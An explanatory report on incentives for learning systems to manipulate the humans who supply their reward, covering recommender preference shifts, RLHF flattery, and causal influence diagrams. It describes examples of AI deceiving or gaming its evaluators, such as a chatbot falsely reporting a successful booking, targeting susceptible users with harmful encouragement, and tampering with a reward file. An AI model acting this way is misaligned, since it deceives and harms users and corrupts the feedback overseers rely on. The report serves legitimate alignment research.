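# Incentives to manipulate the humans who supply reward or feedback

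## How a learner can gain reward through the people who judge it

Many machine-learning systems learn from human reactions. A video site logs which clips people watch to the end, a chatbot's developer collects thumbs-up marks, or paid workers pick the better of two draft answers, and training software then adjusts the system to earn more of that signal. The system can earn more by doing the task better, but also by changing the people who supply the signal, what they can see, or what data the next round of training will use. Researchers who study incentives to manipulate human feedback ask when training rewards this kind of influence, whether trained systems use it in practice, and what developers can do about it. Here, the *evaluator* is whoever or whatever supplies the signal, whether a user, a paid rater, or a second model that stands in for them.

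### Policies, horizons and feedback signals

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program tries actions, receives a number after each one (the reward), and shifts toward the actions that brought higher numbers. Its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines a policy as a function that maps each state of the environment to a probability distribution over actions, and illustrates it with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the action is heater on or heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. Training turns random switching into a sensible rule. Formally, the learner looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

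$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)$$

where $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$, a discount factor between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. Together $T$ and $\gamma$ set the *optimization horizon*: how many future steps of reward count when training judges an action. Training with a horizon of one step, where only the immediate reward counts, is *myopic*.

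A thermostat acts to change the state of a room. When a system acts on a person instead, the state it can change includes the person's mind. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses the symbol $\theta$ for everything in a person that affects how they evaluate an outcome, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and models the system's actions as able to change it. An ordinary learner treats a shift in $\theta$ like any other change that its actions can cause and that affects its reward.

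Recommender systems were the first large-scale case. They choose and order what a person sees on a platform, and according to KGI's *Better Feeds Algorithms That Put People First* (2025), a report from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, they largely determine what users see, read and watch online. Many rank items by predicted *engagement*. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) defines that as an action a user takes on an item, such as a click, like or comment, and includes continuous measures such as watch time. Platforms have a business reason to rank this way. Several of them kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for long periods, and those users spent substantially less time on the service and were less likely to stay. (The comparison was with the full production ranking, which contains more than predicted engagement, so engagement alone may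 not account for the whole gap.)

What a signal rewards depends partly on when the platform records it. A person clicks before seeing the item, so clicks reward what the title and thumbnail promise. *Agentic AI* (2026) recounts one explanation for the move from clicks to watch time, which is that click-through rates favored misleading thumbnails and titles. Watch time is harder to gain with a misleading title, but it is still a measure of behavior, and *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) points out that high-volume behavioral signals disproportionately reflect fast emotional reactions.

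Chatbot developers mostly began with paid raters. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions and collect human comparisons of its answers. They use the comparisons to train a second network, the *reward model*, which scores new answers. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Lambert explains that in the standard setup, one prompt and one answer make up an episode, so the horizon is a single step, though developers can also treat a whole conversation as one longer episode.

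Ordinary users have since become evaluators too. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, list the signals available at Meta: thumbs up and down, emoji reactions, whether the user continues the conversation, the sentiment of the next message, and whether they come back the next day. They trained on heart-shaped "Love" reactions, which users attach to about one message in a thousand. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, note that such feedback costs the provider nothing, that satisfied users tend to use a product more, and that individual reactions allow answers to be tailored to each person. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, cite OpenAI's report that a reward based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down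 ratings contributed to an overly flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025.

### Ten rounds of news

Suppose a news app shows one reader one item per round and receives a reward of 1 for each click. The numbers here are invented. The reader clicks varied news 30 percent of the time, but clicks outrage items only 10 percent of the time for the first three rounds of seeing them. By then, seeing these items has changed the reader's taste, and from the fourth round on the reader clicks them 60 percent of the time.

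Over ten rounds a policy of varied news earns 10 × 0.3 = 3.0 clicks. A policy of pure outrage earns 3 × 0.1 + 7 × 0.6 = 4.5. Which policy wins depends on how far ahead the training looks:

| Horizon (rounds) | Clicks from varied news | Clicks from outrage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

For a horizon $H$ of three rounds or more, outrage earns $0.3 + 0.6(H-3)$ and varied news earns $0.3H$. The two are equal at $H = 5, so outrage earns more only when $H > 5$. Discounting later clicks has a similar effect to shortening the horizon. If the session never ends and the discount factor is $\gamma$, outrage earns more when $0.1 + 0.5\gamma^3 > 0.3$, or when $\gamma$ is above roughly 0.74.

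A myopic learner has no incentive to change this reader's taste, but it will still serve a taste that something else has changed. It shows the reader varied news because that yields 0.3 in the first round, outrage yields only 0.1, and later rounds don't count. It therefore never goes through the three bad rounds needed to create a taste for outrage. If the reader arrives with that taste already formed, perhaps by another app, and still clicks varied news at the old rate, the myopic learner serves outrage from the start.

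The order of the rewards also matters. Suppose outrage gets clicks 60 percent of the time for three rounds and 10 percent afterwards, because the reader tires of it. The myopic learner now picks outrage, and varied news has the higher total only from the eighth round on (2.4 clicks against 2.3). Carroll and colleagues model clickbait this way: it gets clicks immediately but reduces trust later, so only a learner with a longer horizon has a reason to avoid it. A long horizon can therefore encourage manipulation, by rewarding slow influence, or discourage it, by making the learner account for delayed harm to its reward.

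### Five routes, and a boundary

A learner can raise its score by changing who stays to give feedback. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a media outlet whose inflammatory content appeals to people with extreme views and drives moderates away. This may raise a recommender's measured performance although nobody has changed their mind. Whether departures raise the score depends on the metric. If half of 100 users click 60 percent of the time and the other half 20 percent, losing the second half raises the click rate from 40 to 60 percent but cuts the number of clicks per round from 40 to 30. A learner scored on its click rate, or on the accuracy of its predictions, can therefore gain from departures that would hurt a learner scored on total clicks.

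In the ten-round example, the reader stays but comes to want something different. This is usually called a *preference shift*, whatever its cause. In Krueger and colleagues' notation, departures alter $P(x)$, the mix of users who turn up, while a preference shift alters $P(y|x)$, what a given user will click. Telling them apart in practice requires data on individuals, because both can move the average for the whole audience in the same direction.

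Sometimes the evaluator's preferences stay the same, but the evaluator is misinformed. Williams and colleagues built a simulated booking service in which the chatbot's attempt to buy a ticket fails with an error message that the user cannot see. Reporting the failure honestly tends to bring a bad rating, while falsely reporting success can bring a good one because the user gives the rating before reaching the airport. The misleading thumbnail is another example. A learner can influence beliefs within a single step, so limiting its horizon to one step gives little protection.

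A system can gain reward by finding people who are already susceptible, even if it changes nobody. Williams and colleagues call obtaining positive feedback through harmful means *feedback gaming*, and they call the users it can work on *gameable*. In one set of their simulated therapy chats, only 2 percent of users were gameable, and the background text contained hints about who they were. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a sound answer pleases half of all users, while encouragement to go back to drugs pleases 90 percent of the gameable ones and 10 percent of the rest. Encouraging everyone would cut average approval from 50 percent to about 12 percent, but encouraging only the gameable users would raise it to 50.8 percent. The gain is tiny, but approval among other users doesn't fall, and a developer who read a hundred transcripts at random would find about two of the bad ones.

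Finally, a system's output can alter the data on which later systems train. Lambert describes *model collapse*, the worry that models trained repeatedly on their own text will produce narrower text, with fewer rare facts and styles and growing mistakes. Narrower text is easier to predict, so a prediction score could improve as the model gets worse. Lambert adds that mixing in human data and filtering carefully largely avoid the problem, and that leading developers use synthetic text at scale without catastrophe. Feedback logs also narrow, because users can click only on what they are shown. If a feed shows only outrage, its next version trains on a log with no evidence of what else the reader might have liked.

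Krueger and colleagues coined the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by the algorithm's own behavior. Examples include users leaving, changes in their tastes and beliefs, and altered training data. Targeting gameable users is not included, because a system can do that without changing anyone.

An agent that directly rewrites its reward signal is outside the scope of this report. For example, a coding agent might have permission to edit the file that stores its score, and change the 0 to a 1. This edit would not change what any evaluator sees, believes or wants. If the same agent persuaded an engineer to raise the score by hand, it would be influencing an evaluator. The distinction matters for remedies because file permissions can prevent the edit but not the persuasion.

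### Incentives without intentions

Krueger and colleagues separate several meanings of "the system has an incentive to manipulate its users." An incentive for a behavior is *present* if the behavior would raise the score. It is *revealed* to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to perform the behavior more often than chance. It is *pursued* if the learner actually performs the behavior. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*.

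In the ten-round example, there is an incentive to serve outrage if success is measured by total reward, since outrage earns 4.5 and varied news earns 3.0. Myopic training hides this incentive from the learner. Even when training uses a ten-round horizon, which exposes the incentive, the learner may fail to pursue it because it must first find the payoff by chance. A learner that tries outrage at random in one round out of ten will open with three outrage items in a row about once in a thousand sessions, and until it does, everything it has observed favors varied news.

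Good behavior is weak evidence that a system has no incentive to manipulate people. The learner may have been too small or trained too briefly to find the strategy, or some property of the training method may be hiding the incentive without the developer's knowledge. Krueger and colleagues worry most about hidden incentives, because a change to the learning algorithm can reveal them while the performance metric stays the same. Their experiments with small learners produced cases of this. Changes in users are also weak evidence that an incentive exists, because a system can cause them as a side effect of behavior it would have learned anyway. Hiding an incentive from a system does not prevent it from changing its users, and the lack of an incentive to change people's preferences does not give it an incentive to preserve them.

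None of this requires the system to want anything or to represent the user as someone to be fooled. In the booking service example, the model produces many different replies, some of which gloss over the error by chance. Simulated users rate the replies, training makes replies that resemble the well-rated ones more likely, and the cycle repeats. A thumbs-up counts the same whether the booking was real or imaginary, so the update strengthens whatever preceded it. Williams and colleagues make the strong general claim that systems trained to maximize a reward are "inherently incentivized to influence the source of that signal by any means possible." This is best read as a claim about which incentives are present. Training can reveal only some of them because, as Carroll and colleagues observe, a learner cannot carry out influence that takes $N$ steps during training with a horizon shorter than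 $N$. In single-answer RLHF, the influence must work before the rating is given, as flattery, a confident tone, or silence about a mistake can.

Influence is also not bad in itself, since people change their minds because of good arguments and evidence. Krueger and colleagues say they do not want to prevent such changes. Their example of a welcome distributional shift is a collision alarm that makes its own predictions false by prompting drivers to brake. Carroll and colleagues mention educational assistants and therapy chatbots, where beneficial influence may be the main reason to use the product. Researchers define manipulation in competing ways, and the reward does not help choose between the definitions, since a student who rates a lesson highly after understanding a proof can give the same score as one who does so after a compliment. Even showing that a system influenced someone requires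 a comparison with how that person would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues use a system that does nothing as the baseline, but nobody can directly observe that alternative for a person who already spends hours a day on a feed.

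## Causal diagrams of the incentive to influence users

In the ten-round news example, we could calculate that changing the reader's taste would increase the system's reward only because we were given the click rates. Developers seldom know such rates before they train a system. Causal influence diagrams require them to know only which things can affect which others, and let them ask the coarser question of whether the system could gain reward by changing its users at all.

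### Nodes and arrows

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, start with the example of a burglar alarm. A burglar or a small earthquake can set off the alarm, which can prompt the security company to call. The graph has four nodes, with arrows from "burglar" and "earthquake" to "alarm" and from "alarm" to "call". An arrow means that the variable at its tail may directly affect the variable at its head. If a technician trips the alarm by hand, the company may call, but this doesn't affect whether there is a burglar, because effects travel only in the direction of the arrows. The arrows cannot form a loop, so something that changes over time, such as a person's mood, gets a new node at every time step.

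A *causal influence diagram* adds an agent to such a graph. Decision nodes, usually squares, stand for the agent's choices; utility nodes, usually diamonds, for the rewards whose expected sum the agent maximizes; and chance nodes, usually circles, for everything else. An arrow into a decision node, unlike the others, shows the information the agent has when it chooses. Everitt and colleagues' running example is a system that recommends a daily calorie intake (the decision) to improve a user's fitness (the utility). Physical activity affects both fitness and the step count on the user's tracker. The system observes the step count but cannot observe physical activity directly, so of the two, only the step count has an arrow into the decision.

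The diagram contains no quantities. An arrow shows that one variable may directly affect another, and a missing arrow rules this out. To get numbers, an analyst has to add a probability distribution for every node except the decisions, whose distributions come from the agent's policy.

### The instrumental control incentive

The 2019 paper identified the variables an agent would benefit from controlling if it could. For the calorie system, these include the user's physical activity and the tracker's firmware, since a more accurate step count would allow better recommendations. The system may have no means of changing either. By the same standard, a news recommender would benefit from controlling the opinions its readers held before they opened the app. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) moved toward a definition based on what the agent's decision can affect.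 *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gave the version that later work on recommenders uses.

An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ and some possible decision $d$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d}\mid \mathbf{pa}^D\,]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U\mid \mathbf{pa}^D\,]$$

Here $U$ is the total reward, and $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is what the agent observes before it decides. The term $U_{X_d}$ is the reward the agent would get if it acted as it actually does but $X$ took the value it would have had under decision $d$.

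Suppose a site can show a political or an apolitical post, and the political one agitates the reader. Agitated readers click the political post 60 percent of the time, calm readers would click it 20 percent of the time, and calm readers click the apolitical post 30 percent of the time. (These numbers are invented; the variables come from an example in *Agent Incentives*.) The best policy is to show the political post, for 0.6 expected clicks. If the reader saw that post but had the calm mood that an apolitical post would have left, expected clicks would drop to 0.2, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the reader's mood. If calm readers also clicked the political post 60 percent of the time, their mood would not affect expected clicks. There would then be no such incentive, and the agitation the post still caused would be a side effect.

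Everitt and colleagues proved that an analyst can check for this incentive without the numbers. A diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. "Admits" means that some set of numbers compatible with the diagram would produce the incentive. The path is necessary because the decision can't affect $X$ without a path to $X$, and $X$ can't affect the reward without a path to the reward. If either part is missing, the two sides of the formula are equal. To show that the path is sufficient, they construct, for any such path, a case in which the reward depends on $X$ and $X$ depends on the decision.

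In their diagram of a recommender rewarded for clicks, the clicks and the user's opinions after seeing the posts both pass the test. The user's original opinions fail it because the recommender cannot affect them. Everitt and colleagues suggest, as one possible mechanism, that posts provoking strong emotion could raise the click rate because a more emotional user may be easier to predict.

An "incentive" here is weaker than an "intention". *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention, which concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, from an instrumental control incentive, which concerns whether control over a variable would make a difference to optimal policies. The graphical test is the same for both, so a diagram alone cannot distinguish them.

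### A recommender with and without opinions

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) bases its diagram on how engineers usually set up such systems. At step $x$ the recommender has a state $S_x$, which is mostly a record of how recent recommendations did, such as the user's clicks in each news category over the last hour, six hours and day. The recommender chooses an item, $A_x$. The user clicks or doesn't, the state becomes $S_{x+1}$, and the recommender gets a reward $R_x$ based on a comparison of the two states.

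Drawn directly from that description, the diagram contains only click records, recommendations and rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans call it naive, and explain why with two students, Alice and Bob, who have just joined a platform. Both have seen the same three articles about student politics and clicked on all three. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, so the naive diagram implies that they are equally likely to click on an article about federal politics, when Alice is clearly more likely to. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a variable outside the record that affects what happens next, $\theta^T_x$, which represents the user's interests at step $x$ insofar as logged behavior doesn't capture them.

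| Arrow | Meaning | Naive diagram | Extended diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_x \to A_x$ | The recommender sees the click record before choosing | yes | yes |
| $S_x, A_x \to S_{x+1}$ | The old record and the new item shape the next record | yes | yes |
| $S_x, S_{x+1} \to R_x$ | The reward compares successive records | yes | yes |
| $\theta^T_x \to S_{x+1}$ | Hidden interests affect whether the user clicks | no | yes |
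| $A_x \to \theta^T_{x+1}$ | The item can change the user's interests | no | yes |

The story of Alice and Bob supports only the fourth row. It shows that hidden interests affect clicks, and nothing in it requires a recommendation to change anyone's interests. For the last arrow Kasirzadeh and Evans rely on the plausible idea that what people read can modify what interests them, and they do not specify how or how much. Yet the incentive depends on that arrow. With it in place, a new path appears:

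$$A_x \to \theta^T_{x+1} \to S_{x+2} \to R_{x+1}$$

Today's recommendation changes the reader's interests, which affect whether the reader clicks tomorrow's recommendation, and a click brings a reward. Without the last arrow in the table, every path from a recommendation to a reward runs only through click records, which is how designers want the system to earn its reward.

The new path does not pass through $R_x$, the reward for the recommendation that influenced the user. In this diagram, as in the ten-round example, a myopic learner would have no incentive to change users' interests. In the *Agent Incentives* diagram, by contrast, posts can change opinions in time to affect clicks within a single decision. Which diagram is right depends on how quickly the influence works. A misleading thumbnail influences the user before the click, but a taste for outrage may take weeks to develop.

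### Learnable and exploited tampering

Under one of Kasirzadeh and Evans's two definitions, user tampering is *learnable* for a recommender if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect at least one of the variables $\theta^T_t$. The recommender must be able to change the user's interests, and the change must raise its expected reward, so a path in the causal diagram is not enough. This is close to what Krueger and colleagues call an incentive that is present. A recommender that meets the definition may still never learn to tamper.

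A recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in some state, its learned policy $\pi$ makes a different recommendation from $\pi'$, the policy that the same learning process would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. Without influence, the ten-round news reader would never acquire a taste for outrage, and a learner with a ten-round horizon would serve varied news. With influence, if training goes well, the same learner serves outrage in the first round. The two policies therefore differ, so the recommender exploits tampering.

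Read literally, the definition also covers learners that never try to change anyone. Suppose a myopic recommender chooses items at random during training and sometimes shows a reader three outrage items in a row. It learns that such readers now prefer outrage, so it recommends more outrage in that state. The same recommender, trained in a world where recommendations don't influence readers, would return to varied news. The two policies therefore differ in "some state", even though the myopic recommender only serves a taste that already exists. In this example, comparing policies only in states before any taste has changed would distinguish the myopic recommender from one that tries to change tastes.

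The test is also hard to run. An experimenter can delete the arrow from recommendations to interests and train again in a simulation, such as the one in which Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning recommender on artificial users, but not with the readers of a real platform. Also, two large networks trained from different random starting points will behave differently in at least one state, whatever the users are like, so a difference is evidence only if it exceeds the usual variation between runs.

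### Whether the user is part of the reward function

Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering a form of *transition tampering* because a recommendation changes the chance that later items get clicks. In their model, that chance belongs to the transition function, the rule that gives the probability of each next state. The reward function is a fixed formula that converts logged clicks into numbers, and no recommendation alters it. They therefore reject the comparison between the user and a reward function, even though the user's reaction determines the reward for a recommendation.

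They contrast this with a problem from *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), which is set in a small grid world. An agent is supposed to push diamonds into a goal area, but its reward function initially rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the error. The agent can also step on special tiles that switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between minus one and plus one. A standard learner does best by setting both to plus one and collecting everything. The agent cannot change which setting is correct, but tampering moves the actual setting away from it. A reader's interests are not fixed in this way, because recommendations can change them.

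Everitt and colleagues draw the boundary more widely. Their *reward process* includes the implemented reward function, the mechanism that collects its inputs, and any channel through which users can update it. They cite computer scientist Stuart Russell's hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes. If that is true, and the intended task is to serve useful content, they count it as present-day tampering with the reward process. They also describe tampering that corrupts the function's inputs but leaves the function intact. Many cases of influence on users fit this description. A like is supposed to be evidence that a post was useful, and a system that makes people like things more readily weakens that evidence without changing any code. Kasirzadeh and Evans come close to this in an appendix, where they base the reward on observed responses such as reading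 time and add another hidden variable for the traits that affect those responses.

For a recommender with a fixed click formula, Kasirzadeh and Evans are right that the formula stays the same. Their argument does not carry over to RLHF, where human ratings train the reward model, so outputs that sway the raters can change the function that scores later outputs. Everitt and colleagues call influence over such training data *feedback tampering* and classify it as tampering with the reward function. They also acknowledge that one cannot tell from a standard description of states, actions and rewards whether reward function tampering has occurred, because someone must first decide which part of the environment counts as the reward function.

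*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) groups both problems under *delicate state*, meaning parts of the world for which it is hard to specify a reward and which deliberate influence can easily damage. Delicate state includes a user's political beliefs and the hardware that computes the reward. The same path test applies to both, so the label makes little difference when detecting the incentive.

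The label matters more for remedies. Several proofs that an agent will leave its reward function alone assume that the hidden reward parameters have no arrow into the next state. This assumption can be reasonable for a line of code. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that it fails for a user's interests, because a recommender can learn from clicks only because of that arrow. They think that rewarding the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user might still work as a remedy, but developers would then need to distinguish a user's own change of interests from one that the recommender caused.

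### Limits of the path test

The path test can rule out an incentive but cannot establish one. The diagram for the ten-round reader is the same whether the reader, after acquiring a taste for outrage, clicks on it 60, 40 or 35 percent of the time. Over ten rounds, outrage earns 4.5, 3.1 or 2.75 clicks respectively, compared with 3.0 for varied news, so the gain from changing the reader is large, tiny or nonexistent. Everitt and colleagues say that their results do not help compare the strength of different incentives.

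A developer also can't use the test to predict what a particular algorithm will learn, because the incentive is defined in terms of optimal policies and training often stops well short of one. In the reward-tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues expect these incentives to matter mainly for systems capable enough to act on them, but leave open what capabilities that requires.

A finding of no incentive is only as reliable as the diagram it is based on. The test detects no incentive to change opinions in the naive recommender diagram because that diagram has no node for opinions. Everitt and colleagues note that developers often know many of the arrows from their own design choices, since they decide what the system observes and what earns reward. But the arrows that matter most here involve a person's mental states, and developers have to learn about those from evidence.

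### Diagrams for language models

*Causal diagrams of RLHF* already exist in simple form. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) represents a common failure as

$$D \to X \to \hat{Y} \leftarrow U \to Y$$

where $D$ is the model's response, $X$ its surface features (length, bullet points, a confident tone), $\hat{Y}$ the reward model's estimate, $Y$ the true preference, and $U$ the unobserved aspects of preference. With $\hat{Y}$ as the utility node, the path test finds an incentive to control the surface features. The graph shows an extreme case, since no arrow connects the response to the true preference at all. It also has no node for what a rater believes, so it represents influence on the reward model and leaves out influence on people.

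A node for the user's belief is easy to add. In Williams and colleagues' simulated booking service, the path runs from the chatbot's reply to the user's belief about whether the ticket exists, then to the rating, then to the reward.

In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), a language-model agent draws a causal influence diagram of its own task before acting and revises it as it goes. This may make the agent's reasoning easier to check, but the diagram describes the agent's task rather than its training incentives. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which concerns long-lived personal assistants, calls the analysis of existing incentives descriptive. It proposes instead to install an incentive mechanism in the running system and measure whether behavior changes. According to the paper, an incentive that never enters the agent's decision problem has no effect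 on behavior, however well someone describes it.

Shkolnikov's preprint *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) comes closer to the counterfactual test for exploitation. He ran controlled guessing games and stock-trading scenarios on two families of open-weight models to test whether a model's preference for a false statement depends on the benefit of misleading the recipient. In some cases, behavior that looked deceptive arose without the proposed mechanism. In others, interventions gave direct evidence that the recipient's knowledge could affect the model's preference for deceiving.

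## Models of evaluators whose preferences and beliefs can change

A causal influence diagram can show a path from a recommendation through a person's interests to a reward. It doesn't show how the person would judge the change, and they may judge it differently before and after it happens. Carroll and colleagues built a model for this problem, the *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* (DR-MDP). An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, a rule for moving between states, and one reward function. A DR-MDP adds a set of cognitive states and gives each one, $\theta$, its own reward function $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$. The transition rule

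$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

covers the person as well as their surroundings, so an action can change both. Each cognitive state can also score events that happen while the person is in a different one. Someone can object now to being happily deceived next year.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, Bob at first wants no conspiracy theories in his feed. If the system shows him one, he becomes a believer at the next step. If it then stops showing them, he goes back to how he was before.

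| | System leaves Bob alone | System shows a conspiracy theory |
|---|---|---|
| Score from Bob as he was | +10 | −100 |
| Score from Bob the believer | −100 | +100 |

Suppose Bob scores each step as the person he is at that moment. The first exposure scores −100 and each later one +100, so the running total is −100, 0, +100. Leaving him alone earns 10, 20, 30. Influence therefore pays from the third step. (A table in the paper's appendix lists this influence as optimal at every horizon, but the scores support the main text, which requires a horizon of more than two steps.)

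No policy is best by both Bobs' standards. Carroll and colleagues call such a case *normatively ambiguous*, meaning someone has to decide whose standard applies before any policy can be called optimal.

They define influence by comparison with a policy of inaction, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$. A policy $\pi$ influences a person if

$$P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi)\neq P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

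and an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it does this. The definition is broader than the instrumental control incentive because it includes side effects. If a system earned reward for acting randomly, and random actions happened to change people, it would count. The definition also requires a choice of what inaction is, which is awkward for a recommender that has to show something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the inactive choice and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

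### The horizon theorem

Like the news reader's taste for outrage, Bob's change of mind pays only over a long enough horizon. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for finite worlds without chance events. The person starts in cognitive state $\theta_{\text{old}}$, a particular action moves them to $\theta_{\text{new}}$, and nothing moves them back. Let $\bar r(\pi,s,\theta)$ be the long-run average reward per step under policy $\pi$, starting from $s$ and $\theta$, when the person scores each step as they are at the time. Let $s'$ be the state just after the influence, and $\Pi_0$ the set of policies that never influence the person. If some policy $\pi$ and some $\varepsilon>0$ satisfy

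$$\bar r(\pi,s',\theta_{\text{new}})-\max_{\pi_0\in\Pi_0}\bar r(\pi_0,s_0,\theta_{\text{old}})>\varepsilon$$

then at every sufficiently long horizon, all optimal policies influence the person. In words, if the changed person can be kept better satisfied on average than the unchanged one, a system that looks far enough ahead will make the change. The proof works because the cost of reaching $\theta_{\text{new}}$ is finite, while the advantage afterwards grows with every step.

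The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, since he recovers when the system leaves him alone. If he could not recover, the changed Bob would yield 100 per step and the unchanged one 10. The first exposure would yield 110 less than inaction and each later step 90 more, so the total from influence would again first exceed the total from inaction at the third step. The theorem's condition is sufficient for an incentive to exist, but it doesn't guarantee that a learner will pursue it.

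A short planning horizon can also reward influence, which is why a one-step learner picks clickbait. A learner that plans for a session of fixed length serves news until the last step, then switches to clickbait because the lost trust can no longer reduce its reward. A learner that always plans a fixed number of steps ahead (at least two) never reaches a last step, so it keeps serving news.

There may be no single threshold. In another example from the appendix, influence yields a reward of −10 in each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, while inaction yields 1 per step. Influence has the higher total only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so shortening the horizon from 20 steps to 10 would create an incentive to influence.

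### Eight objectives

If changing the horizon doesn't solve the problem, a developer might try to choose a better evaluator. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose scores they add up. One of their test cases, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man named Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike being one. The table shows the best policy under each objective, assuming Bob starts without conspiracy beliefs and the clickbait user starts out trusting.

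| Objective | Who scores step $t$ | Bob | Derek | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at step $t$ | Show theories | Leave alone | News until the last step |
| Myopic reward | The person at step $t$, with no later steps counted | Leave alone | Push toward poetry | Clickbait |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Show theories | Push until the last step | News |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leave alone | Push toward poetry | Clickbait |
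| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the system | Leave alone | Push toward poetry | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at step $t$, with influence forbidden | Leave alone | Leave alone | News |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Leave alone | Leave alone | News |

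Real-time reward scores each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment, since whoever is living through it seems the right one to judge it. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks come close to optimizing this objective. If the system changes someone's preferences, however, their later approval can outweigh their original objection. Myopic reward prevents this by counting only the current step, but it still permits influence that works within one step and gives up the benefits of planning.

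**Final judgment.** The argument for letting the final self judge everything is that people often understand events better in hindsight. But the system can then change the person who will judge it. Even over a single step, it does best to show Bob a theory, because he becomes a believer who scores this +100, while the unchanged Bob would score being left alone +10. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to this objective, because raters judge an answer only after it has had a chance to influence them. They also list RLHF under myopic reward, since the comparison depends on what counts as a step.

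The initial-judgment objective scores everything by the person's starting preferences. This can produce *reward lock-in*, in which the system holds the person in their starting state, even though the objective seems to remove any reason to change those preferences. If Bob starts out believing in conspiracy theories, the system keeps showing them to him, and if he drifts away from them by chance, it draws him back. Collecting his preferences again every month may not help, because a locked-in Bob will ask for the same thing.

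Carroll and colleagues also imagine a cooking game in which a player likes delivering plates and has no interest in onions, but would come to like them by handling them. A robot that serves the player's initial preferences has a reason to keep the player from handling the first onion, even when delivering it would improve the score. In Derek's case, serving initial preferences leads the system to cause a change rather than prevent one. His initial self wants a life of poetry, so the system changes him into someone who dislikes the life it gave him.

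People's preferences change even without an AI system's influence. Natural shifts reward accounts for this by using the preferences people would have had without the system, and penalties for departing from natural shifts build on a similar idea. However, using natural preferences can still reward harmful influence. In the clickbait example, the user would have kept approving of clickbait if it had never let them down, so the system keeps serving it even after it has made the actual user disillusioned. Constrained real-time reward prevents this harm by forbidding the system from changing how preferences would naturally develop, but it would also rule out a tutor who gets a student interested in mathematics.

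**Privileged judgment.** A developer could decide that one version of the person is right, perhaps a calmer and better-informed one. But someone must choose that version, and an ideal version may never exist to give feedback. Choosing a real version doesn't guarantee a good result either, as the example of the ambitious Derek shows.

**Everyone's judgment.** Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". A policy qualifies only if every reachable version of the person rates it at least as highly as inaction:

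$$EU_\theta(\pi)\geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for all }\theta\in\Theta$$

Among the policies that qualify, the system picks one that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another. This permits some influence. If Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher, and the stuck self and both future selves agree that staying stuck is worst, the system may encourage either career. For Bob, though, inaction is the only policy that qualifies. Every reachable self can veto a policy, including selves that only manipulation would produce, so a general-purpose assistant that could turn people into many different selves might be allowed to do very little.

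### How much the comparison proves

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical, and that there may be no straightforward solution. Their examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often failures would occur in a deployed system, because each example has only a few states and the researchers chose the scores.

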